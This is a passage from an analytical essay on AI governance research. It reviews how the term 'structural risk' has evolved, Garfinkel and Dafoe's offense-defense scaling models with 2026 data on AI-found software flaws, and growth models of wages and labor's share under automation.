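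Legal terms would settle part of the dispute. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post listed five: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident. This scale measures how much to blame one person, and the structural perspective adds how likely the next person is to do the same thing. Shah's worry also remains, because a company can use its competitors' behavior as an excuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument doesn't require accepting that excuse, and liability, one of their remedies, makes companies pay for the risks they choose to take.

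### The term in 2025 and 2026

Shah later led the writing of Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), with Dafoe among his co-authors. The plan groups risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment and mistakes replace the category of accidents. In misalignment, the AI in some sense knows that it is acting against its developer's intent, while in a mistake it does not.

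"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" expands the 2019 test to define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems that could not have been avoided simply by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. It says that its four risk areas overlap and don't cover everything, so it doesn't quite reduce the structural perspective to a separate category of risk. Its plan leaves out structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions and a different approach for each risk. That is a sensible limit for a technical document from one company, but it leaves the work Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for to others.

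The examples have changed too. Shah and colleagues list AI companions that distract people from more genuine pursuits, surveillance that makes dictatorships more stable, and a gradual loss of human control as AI takes over economic and political responsibilities. Nearly all their examples are effects of AI on people and society. They discuss pressure to deploy unsafe AI, the subject of the article's other half, under different headings, for instance when they cover mistakes by military AI.

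They add that the causes of structural risks build up slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them. This fits poorly with the plan's assumption that AI research may accelerate until people have very little time to notice and react to problems.

Other recent work uses the phrase more narrowly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that let AI agents do things such as send email and run code, connects structural risks with the large-scale use of agents as imperfect substitutes for people. It concludes that these risks are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialized. That may be true of mass replacement by agents, but it would make little sense as a claim about structural causes in the 2019 sense, which had already contributed to a death in 2018.

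The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the most prominent international assessment, returns to Dafoe's earlier word, "systemic", but changes its meaning. Sam Manning of GovAI was one of its writers. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which it defines as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The two systemic risks it covers are effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Dafoe's nuclear example would not clearly qualify, since one military with better sensors is not widespread deployment. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a third sense, for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, whatever the cause.

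Bengio and colleagues do discuss competition, but in their chapter on managing risk, where they treat it as a market failure that can push companies and countries to trade safety for speed. This is close in substance to the 2019 article. Competition is a reason why other risks are hard to control, and it doesn't need to be listed as a separate risk.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports that they gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity rating of 3.49 out of 5 and a 16.6 percent likelihood of catastrophic harm. The study defines this risk as a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. A disaster caused by such a system could therefore count both under competition and under the risk category for what the system did, so adding the two ratings would count it twice.

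## How attack and defense change as investment grows

Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that states would break into each other's networks before a crisis, especially if AI helped attackers more than defenders. People usually try to predict whether a new weapon will favor attackers or defenders by looking at what it can do. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what happens when both sides get more of what they already have. They modeled ground invasions and the search for software flaws, and in both cases growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later. They called this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

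### What it means for the balance to scale

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Political scientists often express it as a ratio of spending. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that a fixed ratio between attack and defense, such as 3:1, assumes the balance stays the same as spending grows. If it did, $6 million of attack would be just enough to beat $2 million of defense, but nothing guarantees that. For example, a complete border wall gives a country far more than twice the protection of half a wall, because attackers can go around the half. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German plan of 1940 took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as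 much, France might have done notably better.

To allow for this, the paper uses a contest success function, a formula that economists use to relate two competitors' efforts to the result:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, and E[*S*] is the success the attacker can expect on average. Investment could be in dollars or troops. Success could be the area of land captured, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

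The paper then measures the balance in two ways. Success-from-a-ratio fixes the defender's investment at *r* times the attacker's and gives the attacker's expected success:

*F*<sub>*r*</sub>(*D*) = *F*(*D*/*r*, *D*)

Ratio-for-success fixes a level of success, *s*, and compares the defender's investment with the least the attacker must invest to reach it:

*R*<sub>*s*</sub>(*D*) = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *s*}

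A higher value on either measure means that attacking is easier. Both measures depend on *D*, so the balance can change even if the ratio of the two sides' investments stays the same. "Scaling" refers to this change. The two measures usually move together. The examples below use success-from-a-ratio and assume that both sides invest equally.

### Two armies along a border

In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of *N* points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which. Defenders have the advantage of cover, so attackers need *B* times as many troops at a point to break through. An old rule of thumb puts *B* at three. There is also a limit, *M*, to how many troops can usefully fit at one point before they get in each other's way. Under these assumptions the defender does best by spreading its army evenly, while the attacker does best by filling as many points as it can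 to the limit. The force that gets through is

E[*S*] = Σ<sub>*i*=1…*N*</sub> max{0, max{0, min{*M*, *A* − *M*(*i* − 1)}} − *B* · min{*M*, *D*/*N*}}

Inside the sum, the term with *A* is the attacking force at point *i*. The term with *D* is how much of that force the defenders there can destroy, and the rest breaks through.

The paper's charts use 10 points, a *B* of 2 and a limit of 1 unit per point. If each army has 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker puts everything at one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With 2 or 3 units each, 1.2 gets through. With 4 units each, 0.8 gets through, and with 5, nothing does, because the defender now has 0.5 at every point, enough to destroy the 1 unit that can fit there. From then on, even a much larger attacking army fails, because it still can't put more than 1 unit at any point.

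The military idea is old. Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops for the length of its front, and a 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same rise and fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe simplified the idea so that the mechanism was easy to see, which let them look for it elsewhere.

They illustrate the model with the Normandy landings. The Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites, but the Allies still struggled, with congestion on at least one beach. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every plausible site more easily. The Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims if both armies had been much smaller. The example shows how the model applies to a real battle but doesn't test the model, because nobody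 can rerun the landings with different armies.

### Ten flaws in a program

A zero day is a flaw in software that its developers and users don't know about. Criminals and governments collect zero days for later attacks. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four in Windows. In the paper's second model, the attacker gains a zero day when it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. The "defender" is everybody who wants the flaws fixed.

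Let *N* be the number of flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. Then

E[*S*] = min{*N*, *A*} × (*N* − min{*N*, *D*}) / *N*

The attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. If both sides invest *x*, this is *x*(*N* − *x*)/*N* for any *x* up to *N*. It peaks at *N*/4, when each side finds half the flaws, and falls to zero when they find them all.

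Here is a simple illustration, which is not from the paper. A program has 10 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that the attacker holds at least one unpatched flaw is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))<sup>10</sup>

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Unpatched flaws the attacker can expect | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
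|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.48 | 38.5% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94.4% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 9.5% |

The risk starts to fall once each side finds more than 50 percent of the flaws, but it returns to its starting level of 38.5 percent only when each finds 95 percent. If the tools improve only enough to find 80 or 90 percent, the defender would be worse off than with no new tools.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla claimed in 2005 that finding and fixing flaws does little to hinder attackers, because they are unlikely to have found the same ones. In the model, this holds at the top of the table, where the defender has found only one in twenty of the flaws the attacker has found, but not at the bottom, where the defender has found nearly all of them.

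### What the turn depends on

The defender's eventual advantage depends on there being a finite number of flaws, on the defender patching each one immediately after finding it, and on both sides investing similar amounts.

If the supply of flaws is effectively endless, growing investment never starts to favor the defender. As *N* grows without limit, the formula for zero days approaches *A*, so every unit of the attacker's effort produces a zero day and the defender's effort makes no difference. A real program has a limited number of flaws, but its developers add new ones with each update. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that no new flaws appear during the period they model. They thought defenders would win decisively only if their tools could find large majorities of the flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones. A bigger program is also harder to defend with equally good tools. If the program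 in the illustration had 100 flaws and both sides found 99 percent of them, the attacker would still have a 63 percent chance of having at least one zero day.

Slow patching does even more damage. If each side finds a given flaw with probability *p* and the defender repairs only a share *q* of the flaws it finds, the attacker can use that flaw with probability *p*(1 − *qp*). With 10 flaws and both sides finding 99 percent, the chance of at least one usable flaw is 9.5 percent if the defender repairs every flaw it finds, 68 percent if it repairs nine-tenths of them, and 99.9 percent if it repairs half. When defenders repair half or less of what they find, more searching by both sides helps the attacker at every level of investment.

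Repair also takes two steps, because a developer has to write the patch and then users have to install it. Some repairs take years, as with the current switch to post-quantum cryptography.

Unequal investment can help either side. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the 10 flaws and the defender finds 50 percent, the attacker almost certainly has one it can use. If the figures are reversed, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw is about 5 percent. A small volunteer project is therefore at a disadvantage against a government's hackers, while a large software company with better tools than most criminals may have the advantage over them.

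The basic model also assumes that the attacker and defender discover flaws independently. If their discoveries tend to overlap, the defender gains. Two copies of the same AI tool may find much the same flaws, whereas two people searching by hand may look in different places. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero days at any level of investment. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, even though scaling alone would favor attackers at first.

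### Missiles, drones and new kinds of weapon

Garfinkel and Dafoe worked out four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. First, the defender can hold any point that it covers fully. Second, with enough investment, it can cover every point fully. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to be well ahead at one or more points. Fourth, the attack as a whole succeeds at least partly if it succeeds at any point, and otherwise it fails.

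Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the condition of full coverage. If each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, and each missile that gets past has a chance *Q* of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>

With *P* at 80 percent and *Q* at 50 percent, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten, so building more of both keeps favoring the attacker. The interceptors would interfere with one another long before there were enough to form a solid wall that stopped every missile.

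Defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements and fight several opponents in turn, so they might be able to fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible, but far from certain, that swarms would eventually favor the defender.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a later article for a wider audience, Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why they concentrated on quantity. The first dreadnought battleship was a new kind of weapon, while the naval race that followed mostly involved building more of them. The effects of a new kind of weapon are hard to predict because both sides learn how to use it by trial and error. For example, before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defense. The effects of having more of the same weapon may be more regular, and AI makes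 quantity easy to increase because another copy of a program costs little to run.

They admitted that AI's greatest effect might come from a qualitatively new development. This seriously limits their analysis, even for software. An AI system that searches faster for familiar kinds of flaw moves both sides along the curve, but one that discovers a kind nobody knew to look for adds to the stock of flaws, so a defender who was close to finding them all has many more to find.

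### Why the middle may be worst for states

Garfinkel and Dafoe left open whether a shift toward attack makes the world more dangerous. In a later paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that it does only up to a point. In their model, states do best when defense is much stronger, second best when offense is much stronger, and worst in between. They therefore consider the common view only partly right. On that view, a shift toward attack is dangerous because states that are easy to conquer have more reason to fear each other and to strike first.

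The model has two identical states. In each period, both decide how much of their resources to spend on arms, see what the other has spent and choose whether to attack. A war eliminates the loser for good, and the winner takes everything and never needs arms again. The attacker's chance of winning is

*m* × *a*<sub>o</sub> / (*m* × *a*<sub>o</sub> + *a*<sub>d</sub>)

where *a*<sub>o</sub> is the attacker's arms, *a*<sub>d</sub> is the defender's, and *m* is the balance. If *m* is 1, equal armies have equal chances. If *m* is 1/3, the attacker needs three times as many arms for an even chance, and if *m* is 3, the defender does.

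When *m* is very low, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so keeping the peace costs little. As *m* rises, both states have to spend more on arms to keep the peace, which makes them poorer even without a war. Eventually they can no longer afford armies large enough to deter an attack, and war breaks out.

Once offense has the advantage, increasing it further makes war less costly, for two reasons. First, extra arms matter less relative to who attacks, so states have less reason to spend on them. An attacker that doubles its arms against an equal opponent raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent when *m* is 1, but from 90 to 95 percent when *m* is 9. Spending falls only if leaders care enough about the present, because perfectly patient leaders would spend everything on a war that settles matters forever. Second, wars are shorter. Each military operation in the model ends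 in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1), so a war takes two operations on average when *m* is 1 and about 1.1 when *m* is 9.

Napoleon's campaigns fit this quite well. He attacked Austria with 210,000 men and Prussia with 160,000, moving quickly through rich farmland that could feed his troops, and won decisively. Russia was poorer and much larger, which favored the defender. He spent months assembling 685,000 men to invade it, and most of them died, deserted or were captured.

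Bressler and colleagues do not recommend making conquest easier. They point out that leaders have often overestimated offense and started wars that they expected to be quick but that lasted for years, and that uniting by agreement brings the same benefits as conquest without the war. Their result also doesn't hold if war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth it, because then nobody attacks, whatever the balance between offense and defense. They think nuclear weapons may have put many countries in this position.

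A bigger problem is that the model measures welfare by adding up the two states' expected payoffs, so the winner's gains from lasting peace can outweigh the elimination of the loser. The forum post *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, in discussing whether AI could defeat humanity, makes the opposing point that conquered people get little comfort from learning that the conqueror's advantage was temporary. The same applies to offensive-then-defensive scaling, because a defender has to survive the stage that favors offense to benefit from the later one that favors defense.

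The two models' formulas don't directly support the conclusion that AI will push states through the costly middle twice, once as the advantage shifts to offense and again as it shifts back, though that may happen. In Bressler and colleagues' formula, doubling both armies leaves the attacker's chance of success unchanged, which is the assumption Garfinkel and Dafoe rejected.

### AI-found software flaws in 2026

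AI tools for finding security flaws, mostly a prospect in 2019, are now routine. By November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of this year's flaws with the help of AI, Loupia reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

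The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady while the total number of flaws has doubled. That implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws among 100,000, up from about 670 among last year's 48,150. A much narrower count by Google's security analysts, which Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, also rose. They found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate is up by about two-thirds.

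The share of published flaws that are exploited may not mean much. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, deliberately does not calculate it. More organizations may now assign official numbers to flaws, which raises the number published without making software any less safe.

There is more direct evidence on patching. Google's analysts attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to flaws that developers had already disclosed and patched, rather than to a surge in new zero days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Exploitation this fast seems to be common, since Pogorelec's *71% of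 vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that figure from the security firm Rapid7. The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice attackers can learn of a flaw through the defender's discovery.

Developers differ greatly in how fast they can write patches. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft had fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

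That means about 4 percent have been fixed, far below the half that defenders in the illustration need to exceed. But the ledger covers only the fixes made by one date, and maintainers may still fix many of the rest. Microsoft's total may instead overstate protection, because it doesn't show how many customers installed the patches. The need to get patches installed quickly is one reason the later work on societal adaptation covers cyberattacks.

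Attackers seem to have been slower than defenders to use AI to find new flaws. In May, Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, according to Rowe's *Google Reports a First* (2026). A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation, and Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) cites the 1% figure as evidence. This may change, because Google also found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer, which makes them especially valuable to exploit, as Kovacs reports in *Google* (2026).

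These figures can't show whether software has passed the point where more investment by both sides starts to favor defenders, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. In the model, attackers gain if both sides go from finding 5 percent of flaws to finding 10 percent, but defenders gain if both go from 45 to 90 percent. The number of published flaws would double in either case. The counts also leave out the zero days that attackers are keeping secret, which are what the model predicts, and they include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

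Overlap between separate searches would be better evidence. Suppose two teams independently examine the same program and each finds 20 flaws. If only 2 flaws are on both lists, each team has probably found about a tenth of a total of roughly 200. If 18 are on both lists, each has probably found about nine-tenths of the flaws, and few remain undiscovered. Teams using the same AI model would overlap more than this calculation assumes, so the test would need different tools or an estimate of how similar the teams' discoveries are. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested collecting that kind of data in 2019.

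## Growth models and labor's share of income

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe warned that AI could lower labor's share of income and so increase inequality, but he did not model when this would happen or whether workers would end up poorer. Economists study these questions with growth models, which are sets of equations that relate an economy's output to its machines, workers and technology. In most of these models, AI that can replace people well enough makes output grow far faster and drives labor's share toward zero. The effect on wages is much less certain, and wages may rise even as labor's share falls toward zero.

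The Centre lists two works on the subject among its research papers. One, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), surveys the existing models, focusing on the long run. Philip Trammell worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which published the survey, and Anton Korinek at the University of Virginia. The Centre hosts a copy but is not named on the title page. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, reissued the survey in 2023, and Trammell and Korinek revised it in September 2025.

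*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition itself. It lists the Centre as an affiliation alongside the University of Virginia and the think tank Brookings, so it is more clearly a Centre paper. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) also lists the Centre and sets out eight challenges for policymakers, beginning with inequality.

### Labor's share when capital grows 100-fold

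Suppose an economy makes a single product from capital, *K*, and labor, *L*. Economists often describe its output, *Y*, with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (*aK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *a* is the weight on capital and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2 percent more capital per worker. The inputs are gross complements if σ is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1.

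In a competitive market, firms hire until the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. That is the derivative of *Y* with respect to *L*:

*w* = (1 − *a*)*Y*<sup>1−ρ</sup>*L*<sup>ρ−1</sup>

Multiplying by *L* and dividing by *Y* gives labor's share:

*wL*/*Y* = (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup> / (*aK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)

Extra capital changes only the first term in the denominator. That term grows if ρ is positive and shrinks if ρ is negative, so more capital lowers labor's share when the elasticity is above 1 and raises it when the elasticity is below 1.

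With weights of 0.4 on capital and 0.6 on labor, and one unit of each, output is 1 and labor's share is 60 percent. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is one half. When capital rises 100-fold and the number of workers stays the same, the capital term becomes 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the labor term stays at 0.6, so labor's share falls to 0.6/4.6, or 13 percent. Output rises to 4.6<sup>2</sup>, about 21, and the wage rises 4.6-fold, from 0.6 to 2.76.

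| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labor's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 99.3% | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 | 6.3 times as high | 60% | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 21 times as high | 13.0% | 4.6 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times as high | 1.5% | unchanged |

Wages don't fall in any of these cases. With an elasticity of 2, workers get a much smaller share of a much larger output, and capital owners' income rises 46-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, workers get nearly all the income but gain less, because the economy hardly grows. Nobody would build that much capital in such an economy, since the return on each machine would fall to about 0.03 percent of its original level. To keep growing, the economy needs technology that makes workers more productive.

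Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is at most 1 today. Output per person in rich economies has grown about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution because technology has made labor more productive. In their terms, AI becomes transformative when it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital can drive growth on its own.

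*The Windfall Clause* (2020) is the Centre's proposal that AI firms promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. In a footnote, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues wrote that wages rise if the elasticity is below 1 and that labor's share falls if it is above 1. Both statements fit the example, though wages also rise there when the elasticity is above 1.

### How a scarce resource or better robots can lower wages

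Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers as a group gain, though those in the occupations the immigrants are best at may lose. This reasoning assumes that capital and labor are the only inputs and that doubling both doubles output.

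That requirement fails when an input such as land is scarce. Suppose machines substitute perfectly for people, technology stands still, and land receives 5 percent of income. If the combined amount of machines and labor rises 100-fold, wages fall by about 21 percent because far more machines and workers share the same land. If land receives 10 percent of income, wages fall by 37 percent.

Even slight differences between people and machines can offset this. Trammell and Korinek find that when technology improves only the machines, wages rise as long as the substitution parameter ρ is below the share of income that goes to everything except land. If land receives 5 percent of income, wages rise at any elasticity of substitution between people and machines below 20, although labor's share of income still goes to zero.

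Better robots can also draw investment away from the equipment that people use. Suppose some goods need only robots while others need workers with tools, and capital receives a third of the income from the goods that need workers. If robots are already worth building and then become twice as productive, investors move money from tools to robots until both earn the same return. Workers then have fewer tools, and their wages fall by about 29 percent. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress in robots "labor-depleting". Wages avoid falling only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

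### Automating the last tasks

The production function above treats all work as alike. Task-based models instead divide it into many tasks, some of which machines can do. Korinek and Suh make the tasks very small. Teaching an economics course, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank the tasks by how much computation a machine would need, and assume that the most complex task a machine can do grows more complex at a steady exponential rate. If *b* is the share of tasks that machines can do, output is

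*Y* = *A*(*b*<sup>1/σ</sup>*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *b*)<sup>1/σ</sup>*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

*A* is the general level of technology, and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5 in their simulations, so the tasks depend on one another and the slow ones become bottlenecks. At that value, automating half of all tasks can raise output at most fourfold, and automating 90 percent at most 100-fold, however many machines there are. People do the bottleneck tasks, so they receive most of the income when machines are plentiful.

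Automation therefore raises wages at first, because people concentrate on fewer tasks while cheap machines do the rest. But it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, where each extra worker adds less output than the one before. The table applies the formula with *A* set to 1 and σ to 0.5.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 10 units of capital per worker | Wage with 100 units of capital per worker |
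|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 10 units of capital per worker, wages peak when machines can do about 70 percent of the tasks. Past 91 percent, so little purely human work is left that some people do the same tasks as machines, for the same pay. More capital postpones this and makes the peak much higher, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. But once machines can do everything, no amount of capital helps. In one of their own examples, which makes tasks even harder to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. Decades of rising wages are therefore weak evidence that further automation will be good for workers.

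Wage growth also depends on the speed of automation. If AI takes over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, long-run wage growth with the paper's parameters is twice that percentage, provided it is below 9. At 1 percent, which is Korinek and Suh's "business as usual", wages grow 2 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, faster automation makes wages grow more slowly, and above 18 percent wages collapse because capital can't accumulate fast enough.

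Korinek and Suh simulated three other scenarios. In two, AI learns to do every task, within 20 years in one and within 5 in the other, a range they took from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 predictions. In both, wages collapse before full automation, after about three years in the faster scenario, and output eventually grows 18 percent a year. In the third, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse there too, but they start rising again around the ninth year, when capital has caught up.

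The 18 percent growth rate follows from assuming that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, so it is more an assumption than a prediction. If capital produced 0.3 units, the same formula would give 8 percent. Past data can't show how low wages would settle either because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, different versions of the model fit the same history equally well but imply different wages after full automation. They consider the initial rise robust but think the later fall depends on how the transition unfolds.

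The average may also hide large differences between workers. In a variant of the model where people differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more, while competition with machines determines everyone else's pay.

A government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted only to maximize wage growth would start doing so around year 14. Wages would keep rising exponentially, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have. Letting automation continue and sharing the larger output through taxes would in principle leave workers better off, if governments could collect the taxes.

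### When machines do the research

So far, machines have only produced goods. If they also do research, technology itself may improve faster. In a standard model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

*R*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>

*R* is research effort, λ is how much the growth rate responds to it, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as technology (*A*) advances. If machines take over research while production still depends on people, output and the capital available for research rise in line with technology. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>.

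A well-known estimate of λ/β for the whole economy is about one third. If λ is 1 and β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to a quarter, so automating research alone would produce a burst of progress that fades unless the population grows. The ratio may be much higher in the fields that matter most for AI. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving it, which suggests a ratio of 5 if chip research got no help from other industries. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 74 percent, and growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek also cite estimates above 1 for AI software.

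Even a temporary burst could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst could also speed up the development of machines that automate production.

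Automating production as well removes the need for a high ratio. Machines then build more machines, which do more research, which improves the machines. For any value of β, growth accelerates so sharply that output would become infinite within a finite time. Since that can't happen, some limit missing from the equations would have to slow growth first. Korinek and Suh show that this kind of acceleration could also raise wages after a collapse. In their model, wages fall to the level of *A* but no lower, so they rise with *A* if technological progress accelerates.

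In some growth models, automating research may do little to speed up growth. If experiments must be done in sequence, adding researchers soon stops helping. In other models, companies invest in research only because a successful invention earns profits until a better one replaces it. Faster research shortens that period and weakens the incentive to invest, so automation could even slow growth.

### Physical limits, slow adoption and demand for people

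The most direct objection is that no large economy has ever grown this fast. Coefficient Giving examined whether the world economy could grow 30 percent a year by 2100, considering the lack of precedent, diminishing returns to research, and the chance that a few tasks prove hard to automate. It concluded that such growth was plausible but far from certain. Trammell and Korinek answer the objection by pointing out that growth clearly accelerated at the start of the Industrial Revolution, so growth rates need not stay constant.

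They also doubt that natural resources will stop growth soon. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and sunlight delivers energy more than 5,000 times as fast as the world uses it. But the owners' share may have stayed small only because inventors kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. If inventors couldn't keep up with a much faster-growing economy, that share would rise and growth would eventually slow.

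This objection is little comfort to workers. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rose forever. When they added a fixed resource with a 10 percent share, wages peaked after about 10 years, and by year 25 labor was no longer scarce relative to capital.

Slow adoption is harder to dismiss. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek acknowledged that growth was not rising and that the productivity gains from language models had been modest. They answered that if acceleration starts with automated research, there will be little sign of it in economic data beforehand. That may be true, but then ordinary economic statistics can't test the theory very well, and evidence about the pace of research is more useful.

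A shortage of chips could also slow adoption. Korinek and Suh considered what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks but the computers to run it don't yet exist. People keep doing these tasks at first, and their wages fall gradually as companies install more chips. Once people no longer do any of these tasks, further investment raises wages again. The delay gives workers time to adjust without preventing automation.

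Trammell and Korinek argue that full automation does not require rapid progress in AI, because if machines that can do all human work are possible at any fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

People may still prefer to deal with people. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge or lawmaker, that society could reserve for humans even when machines could do them just as well. Enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce and wages growing. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, although engines do nearly all the work that both once did. They suggest that childcare, sports, the arts and religious services could similarly keep people employed.

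Preferences for human workers may weaken. If AI judges became much fairer than human ones, for example, it could be hard to justify leaving decisions to people. The argument that new occupations will keep people employed is weaker still, because people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that have all of them can do new jobs too.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Research on these questions has moved closer to mainstream economics. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), an NBER volume, collects sixteen studies on subjects from innovation to inequality and human purpose. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by the same three economists, proposed nine "Grand Challenges" for the field, including growth, income distribution, decision-making power and geoeconomics. All four also appear in some form in Dafoe's agenda.

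In the chapter *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) offers a different reason why people might keep working. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work but separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people because the computers are more useful elsewhere. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted, Restrepo wrote that much of today's work "may never be automated".

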